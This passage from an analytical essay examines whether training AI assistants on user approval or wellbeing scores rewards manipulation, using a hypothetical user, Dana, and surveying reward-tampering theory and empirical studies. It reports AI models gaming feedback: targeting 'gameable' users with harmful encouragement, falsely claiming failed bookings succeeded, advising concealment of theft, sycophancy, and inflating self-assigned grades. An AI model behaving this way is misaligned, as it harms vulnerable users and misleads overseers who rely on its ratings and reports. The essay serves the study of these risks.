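Everitt and colleagues distinguish two versions of this agent. One plans on the assumption that its later actions will serve whatever reward function is in force then, so it has an incentive to preserve the present one. In Dana's case, it might discourage her from seeing a therapist who could change her mind. The other plans as if the present reward function will govern all its later actions, so it has no such incentive. If the developer updates the reward function as Dana's standards change, both versions choose each reply by the standards she has at that moment, even if she is about to outgrow them.

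Freezing Dana's standards doesn't address her mood. For input tampering, Everitt and colleagues discuss Hibbard's idea of basing the reward on what the agent believes about the world instead of on what its sensors show. An assistant that had just flattered Dana would know why her rating went up, and wouldn't conclude that her life had improved. This approach requires a reward function that can interpret the assistant's beliefs correctly, and observations that sometimes reveal how the task is going. An assistant that hears only how Dana feels has little evidence of whether her life is improving, but it could learn something if she starts to mention people from the walking group by name.

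### Treating her ratings as evidence

In direct learning, the agent tries to maximise the intended reward and treats what the user says as evidence about it. The assistant can't change Θ*, which defines that reward, so Dana's ratings are useful to it only as information. Distorting them would make them less informative without increasing the intended reward.

For this to work, the designer has to specify how ratings relate to the intended reward, including after the assistant has comforted her or persuaded her to expect less. The assistant can't learn this relationship from its data, because nobody observes the intended reward. If the designer assumes that people always report accurately, the assistant will treat a rating it has inflated as accurate.

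Direct learning also assumes that knowing the intended reward function wouldn't help predict how the world will develop. Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that this can't hold for recommender systems, since what users want affects what they click next. The assumption also fails for Dana, because what she really wants affects where she goes on Saturday.

Even when the assumptions hold, the incentive to seek information can cause problems. Everitt and colleagues mention an agent that forcefully interrogates the user about their preferences. A milder version would be an assistant that keeps asking Dana how she is when she wants help with a spreadsheet.

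### Asking a Dana who never met the assistant

Another remedy uses the reward function that would have existed if the agent had followed a fixed, safe policy. The assistant would be rewarded for Dana's actual circumstances, as judged by the standards she would have had if she had talked to a bland assistant or to none. Unlike her standards at the start, these can change as she gets older or makes friends, as long as they would have changed without the assistant.

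To predict how Dana's standards would have developed with the bland assistant, the developer has to assume that the causes of those standards are stable and learnable. Assigning some users at random to the bland assistant and following them would only show how standards develop on average. Carroll and colleagues, in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), point out that records collected under one policy can't readily be used to predict what a user's preferences would have been under another. The developer has to infer the user's state before the first interaction and then simulate forwards.

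It's also unclear what counts as a neutral assistant. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) criticises Carroll and colleagues for defining natural preference shifts as those that follow from random recommendations. A chatbot that gave random replies would be an even stranger baseline.

Even a perfect prediction of how Dana would judge her life if she had never met the assistant has a drawback. Suppose the assistant suggests a choir and Dana comes to love singing. If she had never met the assistant, she wouldn't care about singing, so she would give the choir little credit.

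### Paying only for effects through circumstances

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, generalise several of these remedies. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate. The agent then gets reward only for effects that don't pass through the delicate part. To calculate this, the designer gives the delicate part the value it would have had under a default action:

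reward = rating with actual circumstances, but with the mood and standards that the default action would have produced

In one illustration of path-specific objectives, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns a reward of 1 and the short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the short way, and the agent can push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and takes the short way. An agent with a path-specific objective evaluates the short way as if the person were still there, finds that it earns nothing, and takes the long way. If the person falls in for some other reason, this agent takes the short way.

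In Dana's example, ten comforting conversations would now earn nothing and ten helpful ones would still earn 2.0 on average, even with an immediate survey. The assistant could still respond to her moods, for instance by suggesting the walking group on a day when she is already cheerful. But the calculation holds her mood at its default value everywhere, including where mood affects her circumstances. If she goes to the group only because the assistant's encouragement lifted her mood, the assistant earns no reward for the friends she makes there.

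The method makes an agent safe only if the delicate part is "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in a simulated recommender system where users became more interested in whatever they saw. It slowed the drift in users' preferences without much loss of accuracy, but preferences drifted even when the recommendations were random. An assistant with no incentive to change Dana's standards may still change them by being patient and available at midnight, so that her friends seem disappointing by comparison.

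Experiments alone can't identify path-specific effects beyond a single step, so the designer needs a simulation or further assumptions. Psychological states are also hard to observe. Deciding what is delicate is, in the paper's words, "a complicated ethical decision", which again raises the question of who writes the conditions.

Armstrong and Gorman (2021), in *Counterfactual control incentives*, raise a problem for any method that replaces one real value with an imagined one and leaves the rest of the world unchanged. In their example, an AI chooses opponents for new players of a mobile game to get them to buy expensive items. A player who loses to someone with a flashy mace comes to overvalue maces, and also learns how to fight with one. The designer tells the AI to predict purchases as if the player's ranking of the weapons hadn't changed. But the AI has no data on players who learned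 about maces without also overvaluing them, so it may attribute the purchase to the knowledge and keep choosing the opponent with the mace.

Something similar could happen to Dana. In the conversation that lowers her standards, she also learns how many friends other people have. If the developer protects her standards but not her knowledge, the model may attribute her higher rating to the knowledge, in which case the assistant will keep having that conversation.

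One of the researchers behind *Agent Incentives* replied to the post, agreeing that removing an agent's incentive to control something doesn't protect that thing from side effects. Armstrong and Gorman's problem seems worse than a side effect, because the agent can end up acting just as it would if it were trying to manipulate the player.

Ashton and Franklin's objection would remain even if all the predictions were accurate, because causal analysis can't distinguish welcome changes in people's preferences from unwelcome ones. One of the two researchers, for example, dislikes mushrooms and wishes he didn't, because he feels he is missing out. Ashton and Franklin propose that systems should learn such preferences about preferences, and ask people before changing what they want.

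For Dana, this would mean asking whether she would like to mind less about having few friends. If she said yes, the assistant could openly help her with that. Ashton and Franklin concede that a system might also influence these higher preferences first to get permission. For example, an assistant could persuade Dana that it would be nice to want less before asking her.

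## What training on users' reactions produces

Causal diagrams can show that an assistant might raise its reward by influencing a person's mood, but finding out whether training would lead it to do so requires training a model. Researchers have trained models on hearts, thumbs and ratings. These signals reflect approval rather than wellbeing, and people can approve of a reply that will harm them.

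Researchers can still use approval to test the third premise, that training favours whatever raises the signal most easily, because training works the same way on either kind of signal.

### Hearts at Meta and thumbs at OpenAI

Users of Meta's chatbot can leave a heart on a reply, and do so for about one message in a thousand. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which replies would get a heart. They then trained versions of Meta's Llama model on a mix of rewards for helpfulness, safety and predicted hearts.

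In a live test, the version that gave the most weight to hearts received 28% more of them than the version that gave them no weight, but its helpfulness score fell by 16%. Its replies became more cheerful and contained about half as many follow-up questions. The largest gains in hearts came in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

The model also began to say goodbye too early. People often leave a heart as a conversation ends, so the reward model gave farewells high scores. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%, and in some conversations the model said it at every turn. This was an error in the reward model, and the early goodbyes probably pleased nobody. Real users left more hearts, so they did like the cheerfulness, but the test didn't measure whether it did them any good. A version with a third of the weight on hearts received 9.7% more hearts, lost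 only 4% in helpfulness and didn't repeat its goodbyes.

OpenAI's overly agreeable GPT-4o update of April 2025 was a more public failure. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. It began restoring the previous version on Monday.

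The GPT-4o update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". But the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, so it is unclear how much of the flattery the ratings caused.

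Before the release, some expert testers told OpenAI that the model felt slightly off. The company released it anyway, because its automated evaluations looked good and the users who tried it seemed to like it. Those user tests were very unlikely to reveal the problem, because they measured much the same kind of approval that the training had rewarded. A developer who used the same wellbeing surveys to train a model and to approve it would have the same difficulty detecting problems.

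### Simulated users who reward bad advice

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used simulated users because it would be unethical to train a model on vulnerable people just to see how far it goes. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to be safe, and had language models play the users and rate its replies from 1 to 10. After each round, they trained the model towards its replies in the top-rated sixteenth of conversations and away from those in the bottom sixteenth.

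They built four settings:

- In therapy-style conversations, users describe a temptation, such as drinking, gambling or theft, and give higher ratings to replies that encourage it.
- In booking conversations, the assistant's booking tool fails, but users can't see the error.
- In advice conversations, users are unsure whether to try something harmful. If they do try it, they have a good experience and may rate later replies more highly.
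- In political conversations, users' questions reveal their opinions.

Harmful behaviour appeared in all four settings within a few rounds. The model encouraged the temptations, left out the risks of harmful choices and agreed with extreme political views. It told users that failed bookings had succeeded, or tried to talk them out of the trip. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a lottery habit wonders about selling medicine from work to pay for tickets. The trained model calls her plan "clever" and tells her to watch the inventory closely so that nobody notices.

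Most people presumably don't want this from a therapist. Williams and colleagues therefore ran versions of the therapy setting in which only some users were "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could win their approval, while the rest preferred sound advice. The model received a short profile of each user, and the profiles of gameable users suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harm with them and behaved well with almost everyone else.

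The model learned to treat gameable users differently even when their profiles didn't mention gullibility. In one run, the profiles differed only in the user's favourite colour, and the model learned to give harmful encouragement to people who liked red. In another, both kinds of user opened with identical messages, so the model could tell them apart only by talking to them. It gave harmful replies in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with other users.

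Averages can hide behaviour that a model shows only to some users. When 2% of users were gameable, the trained model scored the same as the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. An average wellbeing score could similarly rise while a small group of users got worse advice than before.

Williams and colleagues also tried to prevent the harm by having another model, GPT-4o-mini, veto conversations it judged harmful, so that they wouldn't serve as good examples in training. This often helped, but none of the four versions they tried was best in every setting. In the booking setting, the veto stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead. In the therapy setting, the veto caught the worst replies, but borderline ones got through, and the model still learned from them to encourage harm.

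Mixing in ordinary safety training did little to reduce the harm, even when it made up 75% of the data. But it improved the model's scores on the standard tests, which could give a developer false confidence.

The main weakness of the experiment is that the researchers prompted some simulated users to reward encouragement to gamble, so the results can't be used to estimate how many real people would. Williams and colleagues also concede that the advice setting is unrealistic, because harmful choices there lead to better ratings. They argue that a small minority of such users is enough to produce harmful behaviour, which seems fair. The conversations were also very short. When the researchers trained on conversations of up to ten steps, training became unstable and harmful behaviour didn't increase much beyond what one or two turns had produced.

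They call the behavior they found "feedback gaming" and reserve "tampering" for deeper and more lasting influence, such as changing what people value. Their model mostly learned what users already wanted to hear, so the experiment is better evidence about flattery than about an assistant that lowers someone's standards.

### Advice that takes the user's side

Real people also reward validation, though in a milder form. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) compared 11 models with human advisers. The models endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did. On Reddit posts where the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

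They then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In the first two, 1,605 people imagined themselves in a dispute in which online readers had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either affirmed or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it over eight turns with an affirming or a critical model. The affirming model endorsed users about as often as leading commercial models do.

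After the live conversations, people who had talked to the affirming model rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale. They were half a point less willing to apologise, change their behaviour or otherwise repair the relationship. In an exploratory analysis of letters to the other person, 75% of people who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received affirmation.

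Across the experiments, participants rated the affirming replies 9–15% higher in quality. In the live conversations they also trusted the affirming model more and were more inclined to use it again. Telling people that a reply came from an AI made them rate it lower, but it didn't significantly weaken the reply's effect on their judgement.

Cheng and colleagues didn't train a model on these ratings, but a developer could, and the training would reward affirmation. Suppose Dana falls out with someone from the walking group. An assistant that takes her side would get a better rating that evening, but she would be less likely to make up with one of her few friends in the city.

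The experiments had no neutral condition, so part of the gap may reflect dislike of being criticised. They measured what people intended to do, but didn't check whether anyone made amends. In the live experiment, nobody independently judged who was in the wrong, so some participants may have been right not to apologise. The experiments with imagined disputes avoid this problem, and their effects were larger.

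### Ratings before and after regret

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) found something similar in ordinary use of Anthropic's Claude. The study used automated classifiers to look for "disempowerment potential" in 1.5 million conversations. A conversation has this potential if it could lead someone to believe falsehoods, or if the person hands over moral judgements or personal decisions to the AI. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind, potential for false beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

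Among more than 500,000 interactions that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a thumbs-up more often than average. This doesn't prove that users preferred the disempowering replies, because the ratings apply to whole conversations and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different answer.

The pattern reversed when users had acted on the AI's words and come to regret it, with approval well below average. Some had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude drafted, then returned to write things like "it wasn't me". But when users had adopted a false belief, approval stayed above average, and most went on believing it. Waiting for consequences seems to correct people's ratings only if they realise something went wrong.

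Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless replies. They generated 32 replies to each of 360 invented prompts and selected those the model scored highest. Stronger selection neither substantially raised nor lowered the share of disempowering replies. Developers who combine user approval with other standards may therefore avoid much of the increase in disempowering replies that training on thumbs-up data alone could produce.

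Developers could also reward the length of conversations, but this might teach a chatbot to flirt. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that after a message expressing romantic interest, from either the user or the chatbot, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long. Rewarding length would teach flirting only if the romance kept people talking, and it may instead be that people who were going to talk for hours anyway were more likely to become romantic.

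### Does the model have to want the reward?

Some researchers, including shard theorists, object that trained models don't aim at reward, since a model doesn't have to represent its reward at all. Training might give it habits of kindness or honesty without making it pursue a high score. If so, there may be no more reason to expect it to wirehead people than to wirehead itself.

But the third premise doesn't depend on what the model aims at. A reply becomes more common if the model sometimes produces it and it gets a higher reward than the alternatives. In a typical round, Williams and colleagues sampled 160 conversations in an environment and kept the ten highest-rated as positive examples. Suppose three of the 160 encourage a gambler, and those three get the highest ratings. Encouragement then makes up about 2% of what the model wrote but 30% of the good examples it learns from, so the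 model encourages gamblers more often in the next round. Their method relied entirely on this process to find replies that users would reward, and it still led to the harmful behaviour quickly.

The trained model's reasoning is also consistent with this reply. When the researchers let the model write private notes before answering, it almost always justified harmful encouragement as good for the user, although in some notes it was also willing to deceive the user for their own benefit. The notes may not reflect what produces the answer, but they make it plausible that a model could learn to please people in ways that harm them without aiming for high ratings.

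In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) tested an even easier way to get reward. They had small language models do a task and then grade their own work, with an update rule much like the one for Dana's assistant. When its own grade was the reward, one model's reward for summarising news articles rose to about 0.95 out of 1, while its accuracy stayed near 0.05. A copy rewarded by an outside measure reached an accuracy of about 0.20.

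A third copy graded itself, but its grades didn't affect its reward. It was also overconfident, but much less so, which suggests that the link between grade and reward caused the rest of the inflation. Another model reached 75% accuracy in arithmetic while still inflating its grades. Similarly, Dana's assistant might help her first and then comfort her before the survey. But changing a person's feelings is harder than inflating a grade, which takes a model only a few characters of text.

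The objection limits the argument in one way. Training can only strengthen behaviour that the model tries, so a model that doesn't aim at reward has no reason to look for anything like Yudkowsky's happiness drug. If a developer started with a model that never flattered anyone, training would also have no flattery to amplify. This is hard to guarantee in practice. Even the model in the simulated therapy conversations had behaved almost entirely well at the start.

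### From approval to wellbeing

Training on wellbeing scores selects for whatever raises them, just as training on approval selects for whatever raises approval. The behaviours it favours might differ, however, because flattery raises scores on a survey taken well after the conversation only if its effect lasts until then. Trials that follow people over weeks are needed to find out whether an assistant's effect on mood can last that long.

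A wellbeing score also has an advantage over a thumbs-up, because it can reflect harm that users don't blame on the assistant. Some of the Claude users who adopted false beliefs lost money or damaged their relationships, but most of them didn't regret what they had done, so they had no reason to give the conversation a thumbs-down. The losses could still have lowered their life satisfaction, and a reward based on it would then have penalized the assistant.

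Some recent training methods use people's reactions only as a supplement. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026) treats a simulated user's next message as noisy evidence of how well the agent's previous steps went, but keeps verified task completion as the main objective. *MIMESIS* (2026) also trains agents in conversation with a simulated user. It rewards them for the task and uses the simulated user's thoughts and reactions to write coaching notes on individual replies. A booking agent trained this way would gain little by pleasing a customer whose booking had failed. To protect Dana in the same way, a developer would need a way to verify that she had made a friend.

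## How far software can change how people feel

The second premise is that an assistant can change a person's feelings or standards without changing their circumstances. The best tests are randomized experiments that vary what software shows people or how it talks to them. The largest took place on Facebook in January 2012, almost eleven years before ChatGPT's release.

### Withholding friends' emotional posts

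Facebook's News Feed shows each user a selection of their friends' posts. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) reports two parallel experiments that altered this selection for 689,003 people for one week. One experiment left out some posts containing a positive word, and the other left out some containing a negative word. Each such post had between a 10% and a 90% chance of being left out each time the feed loaded, depending on the user. Users could still see all the posts on their friends' own pages.

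Each experiment had its own control group, because positive words appeared in 46.8% of posts and negative words in only 22.4%. If a user lost 10% of the positive posts, a matching control user lost 4.68% of all posts, chosen at random.

The researchers then looked at what the users themselves wrote that week. A program called Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC) calculated what percentage of each person's words were on its lists of positive and negative words. The changes, compared with the control groups, were as follows.

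| Posts withheld | Positive words in users' own posts | Negative words in users' own posts |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | −0.1 percentage points (d = 0.02) | +0.04 points (d = 0.001) |
| Negative | +0.06 points (d = 0.008) | −0.07 points (d = 0.02) |

Here d is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much people vary. The largest effect amounts to one fewer positive word per thousand. If you picked a person at random from each group, the one shown fewer positive posts would have the lower score about 50.6% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

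Kramer and colleagues argue that effects this small still matter. They had changed very little about the feed, and a person's mood depends on everything else that happens in a day. They estimate that even an effect of d = 0.001 would have corresponded to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day across Facebook in early 2013.

A popular assistant has hundreds of millions of users, and a comparison of two groups of about 40,000 people would usually detect an effect of 0.02 standard deviations. Training could therefore favour a way of talking whose effect on any one person is far too small to notice. But the resulting assistant could raise the signal only by about as much as its best tactics do. If those tactics raised it by 0.02 standard deviations, the third premise might hold, but users would feel much as they did before.

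### Whether the words show feelings

The main dispute about the Facebook experiment is whether it measured emotion, since nobody asked the users how they felt. Kramer and colleagues cite earlier research in which LIWC scores correlated with self-reported and physiological measures of wellbeing.

*Does Counting Emotion Words on Online Social Networks Provide a Window* (Kross, Verduyn and colleagues, 2019) reports four studies that asked young adults how they felt throughout the day. The participants' feelings didn't predict how many emotional words they used on Facebook, and the word counts didn't predict their feelings. When human judges rated how emotional the same posts were, the ratings did predict how people felt, so the posts evidently contained information about mood that the word counts missed.

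A huge sample doesn't solve this problem. When Kross and colleagues simulated more and more observations, statistically significant relationships between words and feelings eventually appeared, but in three of the six models their direction was the opposite of what theory predicts. Word counts do no better with speech, according to The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine. It describes a study that found no association between 1,579 measurements of everyday talk and people's reported mood.

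The users may simply have been imitating their friends. Someone whose feed contains fewer cheerful posts might write fewer cheerful words without feeling any worse. Kramer and colleagues reply that mimicry alone can't explain why people wrote more positive words when the feed hid negative posts.

Galen Panger, then a doctoral candidate at the University of California, Berkeley, points out a flaw in this reply. Hiding posts of one kind raises the share of every other kind. If the feed drops half of the positive posts, negative posts rise from 22.4% of the feed to about 29%. A user who copies the feed's tone would then write fewer positive words and more negative ones, which is the pattern in the table. Panger concludes that the experiment doesn't settle whether Facebook affects wellbeing, and suggests that researchers could have asked people about their mood through phone notifications.

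The experiment is better known for the row over consent. The researchers treated users' acceptance of Facebook's Data Use Policy as informed consent. Cornell University, where two of them worked or studied, had decided that its rules on human research didn't apply because Facebook had run the experiment for internal purposes. The journal, PNAS, stood by its decision to publish. But its editor-in-chief, Inder Verma, wrote in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* that it was a matter of concern that Facebook may not have fully followed the principles of obtaining consent and letting people opt out. A company that trained an assistant on its users' moods would also face the question of whether they had consented.

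### Feeds and reported feelings

In a later study, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) had 1,256 volunteers install a browser extension that could reorder their X feeds. People used X as usual for three days. For the next week, the extension moved politically hostile posts far down the feed for some people and inserted extra ones at random positions for others. A slider occasionally appeared among the posts so that people could rate how angry, sad, calm or excited they felt, from 0 to 100.

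Compared with their control groups, people who saw fewer hostile posts reported about 5 points less anger and 4 points less sadness, and those who saw more reported about 5 points more anger and 4 points more sadness. Calm and excitement didn't change. The extension added only about 11 posts per person per day, and around three quarters of the participants noticed no effect on their experience of X.

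This is much better evidence for the second premise than the Facebook experiment, because people reported their feelings and the experiment changed nothing in their lives except the order of some posts. However, the sliders appeared at the point in the feed where a hostile post had just been added or removed. After the experiment, Piccardi and colleagues asked people about their emotions on social media over the previous week and found no significant effect. They conclude that the emotional effects were probably short-lived.

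A longer experiment, reported by Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, found no change in wellbeing. Over six months around the 2024 US election, the researchers tested five ways of ranking posts in the feeds of 9,386 people on Facebook, X and Reddit, such as promoting posts that both Republicans and Democrats would value. Hostility between supporters of the two parties fell slightly, by 0.03 standard deviations, but people reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. The researchers also put one survey question a week into the feeds, and the results were "all null I'm afraid", according to *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, a summary of the project.

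These ranking methods aimed to reduce political hostility or improve people's knowledge of the news, and the extension worked only on desktop computers. A feed designed to cheer people up might affect their mood more. A feed is also limited to posts that other people have written, whereas a chatbot can respond to what someone has just said about their own life.

### Five minutes with a chatbot

*Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (Heffner, Qin and colleagues, 2025) compared talking to a chatbot with writing in a journal. Both groups drew on the same twelve topics, which ranged from gratitude to guilt and hurt feelings. The 193 people who kept a journal wrote about all twelve for about a minute each, while the 334 people with a chatbot discussed three for about five minutes each. After every topic, people answered "How happy are you right now?" on a scale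 from 0 to 100.

The chatbot users were happier than the journal writers after nine of the twelve topics, and the gap was widest for the most painful ones. A language model then rated the tone of each message from 0 (very negative) to 10 (very positive). The chatbot followed the user's tone but stayed more cheerful, roughly according to this line:

chatbot's tone = 3.9 + 0.59 × user's tone

A user whose tone was a bleak 2 would typically get replies at about 5. The user's tone then rose by almost a point with each exchange on painful topics, but fell slightly on pleasant ones.

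Heffner and colleagues also fitted a formula for predicting happiness from the user's messages. It compares the first message with a neutral 5 and later messages with the first. Leaving out each person's usual level of happiness, it is:

change in happiness = 2.20 × (first − 5) + 0.55 × (middle − first) + 0.97 × (last − first)

Suppose Dana begins at 2, averages 4 in the middle and ends at 6. The first term lowers her predicted happiness by 6.6 points. The middle messages add back 1.1, though their effect wasn't statistically significant, and the last message adds 3.9. The chatbot can't change her first message, but if it were rewarded for her answer to the happiness question, it could gain by getting her last message to score higher. However, the formula describes a correlation, and Dana's tone might improve because she already feels better.

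The experiment doesn't prove that the chatbot's words cheered people up. Heffner and colleagues found no difference between the groups' opening messages, which suggests that both groups started in a similar state. But the journal writers rated their happiness after a minute of recalling something painful, while the chatbot users rated theirs after five minutes of conversation. Some of the gap may come from the extra time, or from being able to talk about something else. The researchers also didn't ask again later, so the result applies only to happiness reported right after the conversation.

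### Advice that people follow

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the effects of one conversation last. This is the research on advice that Anderson and colleagues cite. The team, mostly from the UK AI Security Institute, had 2,302 British adults talk to OpenAI's GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies and interests.

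Two to three weeks later, 95% of the participants came back. Among those who had discussed a problem, 75.6% said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group, who had also received some advice. People followed high-stakes advice about as often as trivial advice.

The researchers measured wellbeing by combining ten questionnaires, on topics including mood, anxiety, sleep, physical symptoms and social life, into a single score. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored slightly lower than the hobby group, by 0.09. At the follow-up the difference was 0.02, which the researchers couldn't distinguish from zero. The lift from talking about hobbies had gone, and both groups were roughly back where they had started.

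This counts against the idea that a pleasant conversation can raise a late wellbeing score, but it is also discouraging for an assistant that tries to help. In the example of Dana, practical help worked 40% of the time and raised her rating whenever it did. In the study, most people said they had acted on the advice, yet it did no more for their wellbeing than a chat about gardening would have. Two or three weeks may be too short to find a new job or repair a friendship, and the researchers didn't measure either. The study also had no group that talked to nobody, so the researchers couldn't rule out that both kinds of conversation helped a little.

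At the follow-up, the researchers also asked people whether the advice had made them feel better. Those who had followed it answered about one point higher on a five-point scale than those who hadn't, and the gap was just as large among people who had only discussed hobbies. Rewarding an assistant for these answers would encourage advice that people are likely to follow, such as suggestions to do what they already planned. The combined wellbeing score is a safer measure because it compares people's answers before and after without asking whether the chatbot helped.

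People who followed the advice improved more on the combined score, but again this happened in both groups. They may have been more motivated to begin with, or keener to report good news. People randomly assigned a chatbot that had information about them scored 0.05 higher at the follow-up than people whose chatbot had none. Training on a late survey would favour a difference like this, which looks harmless because the most likely explanation is that the advice fitted their situation better.

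### A month of daily conversations

One conversation may be too little to change how someone feels for weeks. Kirk and colleagues ran a month-long trial in which the appeal of a warm assistant faded as attachment to it grew. They also asked people how they felt before and after each conversation. Relationship-seeking models left people in a better mood than models that avoided relationships, by an average of 2.5 points on a 100-point scale. The effect wore off with repetition, as people's mood after talking to the relationship-seeking models fell by about 0.12 points per session. The 0.04-point decline with the other models wasn't statistically significant.

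At the end of the month, the researchers measured depression, anxiety, loneliness, social connection and general wellbeing with standard questionnaires. The relationship-seeking models made no difference to emotional health, with an estimated effect of 0.00 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05). The estimated effect on social health was 0.04, also too small to distinguish from zero.

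The same participants and models therefore produce different results depending on when wellbeing is measured. Rewarding mood straight after each conversation would lead a developer to train a warmer assistant, but rewarding the questionnaires at the end of the month would give no reason to do so.

Kirk and colleagues also randomly assigned people to discuss either emotional topics or British politics. The emotional conversations were more likeable at first, but after a month the people who had them reported slightly worse emotional health than the politics group, by 0.06 standard deviations. To find out whether the emotional conversations had done harm, the researchers compared both groups with 1,506 people in a second trial who had talked to the AI only once. Compared with those people, the politics group had better emotional health and the emotional group had about the same. This comparison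 is weaker because people weren't randomly assigned to the two trials, but it suggests that people who talked about their feelings every day could have spent that time better on a different conversation.

For attachment, the researchers had behavioural evidence as well as self-reports. At the end of the study, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI, and 44% did. The odds of doing so were twice as high after a month of conversations as after a single one. About 23% of participants came to miss the AI more over the month while liking it less. Feelings of closeness seem to depend more on repeated use than on personalisation. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) found this after having 992 people seek relationship advice from a chatbot on five consecutive days.

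Luettgau and Kirk both measured wellbeing by self-report, as most wellbeing rewards would. Neither trial found a lasting rise in scores. Such a rise, with no other improvement in people's lives, would have been direct evidence of the lasting contentment that the argument predicts. People followed the advice, enjoyed the company or missed it afterwards, but their wellbeing stayed about the same. That is a good reason not to use approval or return visits as a measure of wellbeing, but it doesn't show that ordinary assistants can make people lastingly content. Clinical trials of chatbots built to treat depression and anxiety are a better place to look for lasting changes in how people feel.

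### Eight weeks of hidden argument

None of these trials measured the standards by which people judge their lives, which are harder to test than moods. The closest evidence comes from research on persuasion, because a standard is partly a belief about what is normal or reasonable to want.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether a familiar assistant can slowly change someone's mind without saying so. They built a chatbot platform that 3,160 American voters used for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each user's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The other groups had an ordinary chatbot, and at the end some people in those groups had a single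 conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to persuade them.

The eight weeks of hidden argument moved people's views by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no version of the question, these shifts were 1 and 21 percentage points.

A lack of openings explains part of this. The chatbot brought up basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was meant to persuade never saw it mentioned. But even among those it did reach, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations. People with more openings heard the argument more than twice as often as people with few, but changed their minds no more than the others did. The remarks were also brief, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

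Users of the covert chatbot were also slightly more likely to say that it was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it. A reward based on wellbeing wouldn't directly penalise the chatbot for this, but a company that lost customers as a result would.

The result eases the concern that an assistant could lower people's standards through passing remarks, but less so for longer conversations. In a side experiment, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot instructed to present it either favourably or in a balanced way. The favourable version moved attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations, and three weeks later the difference was still 0.101, 60% of the original effect.

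If a change in Dana's standards faded at the same rate, the 0.25 points she gained from each conversation about expecting fewer friends would shrink to 0.15 after three weeks. Practical help that works 40% of the time is worth 0.2, so training on a survey taken then would favour help. If help worked less than 30% of the time, training would favour lowering her standards. These figures assume that changes in people's views about their own lives fade like changes in their views about social media, which these trials did not test.

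An assistant could probably bring up Dana's expectations more easily than basic income, because she would raise the subject herself whenever she mentioned an empty weekend, and the assistant could answer at length without hiding anything. Velez and colleagues also only gave their chatbot instructions, with no further training, and they acknowledge that training a model for persuasion can make it more effective. On the other hand, they chose basic income because few Americans have firm views on it, while Dana has had years to form a view of how many friends she wants and is reminded of it every Saturday.

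## Mental-health chatbots: symptom reports and daily functioning

In trials lasting weeks, general assistants left people's wellbeing roughly unchanged. Chatbots built to treat depression and anxiety have done better. Their users often report fewer symptoms than comparison groups do, sometimes months later, so these trials are the best evidence that software can improve a wellbeing signal for more than a few hours. But nearly all of the evidence comes from users' own answers to questionnaires, which can improve more than their lives do.

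### What the questionnaires ask

Most trials use two short scales. On the PHQ-9 (Patient Health Questionnaire-9), people rate how often each of nine symptoms of depression has bothered them over the past two weeks, from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day), for a total of 0 to 27. The GAD-7 uses the same ratings for seven symptoms of anxiety, such as being unable to stop worrying, for a total of 0 to 21.

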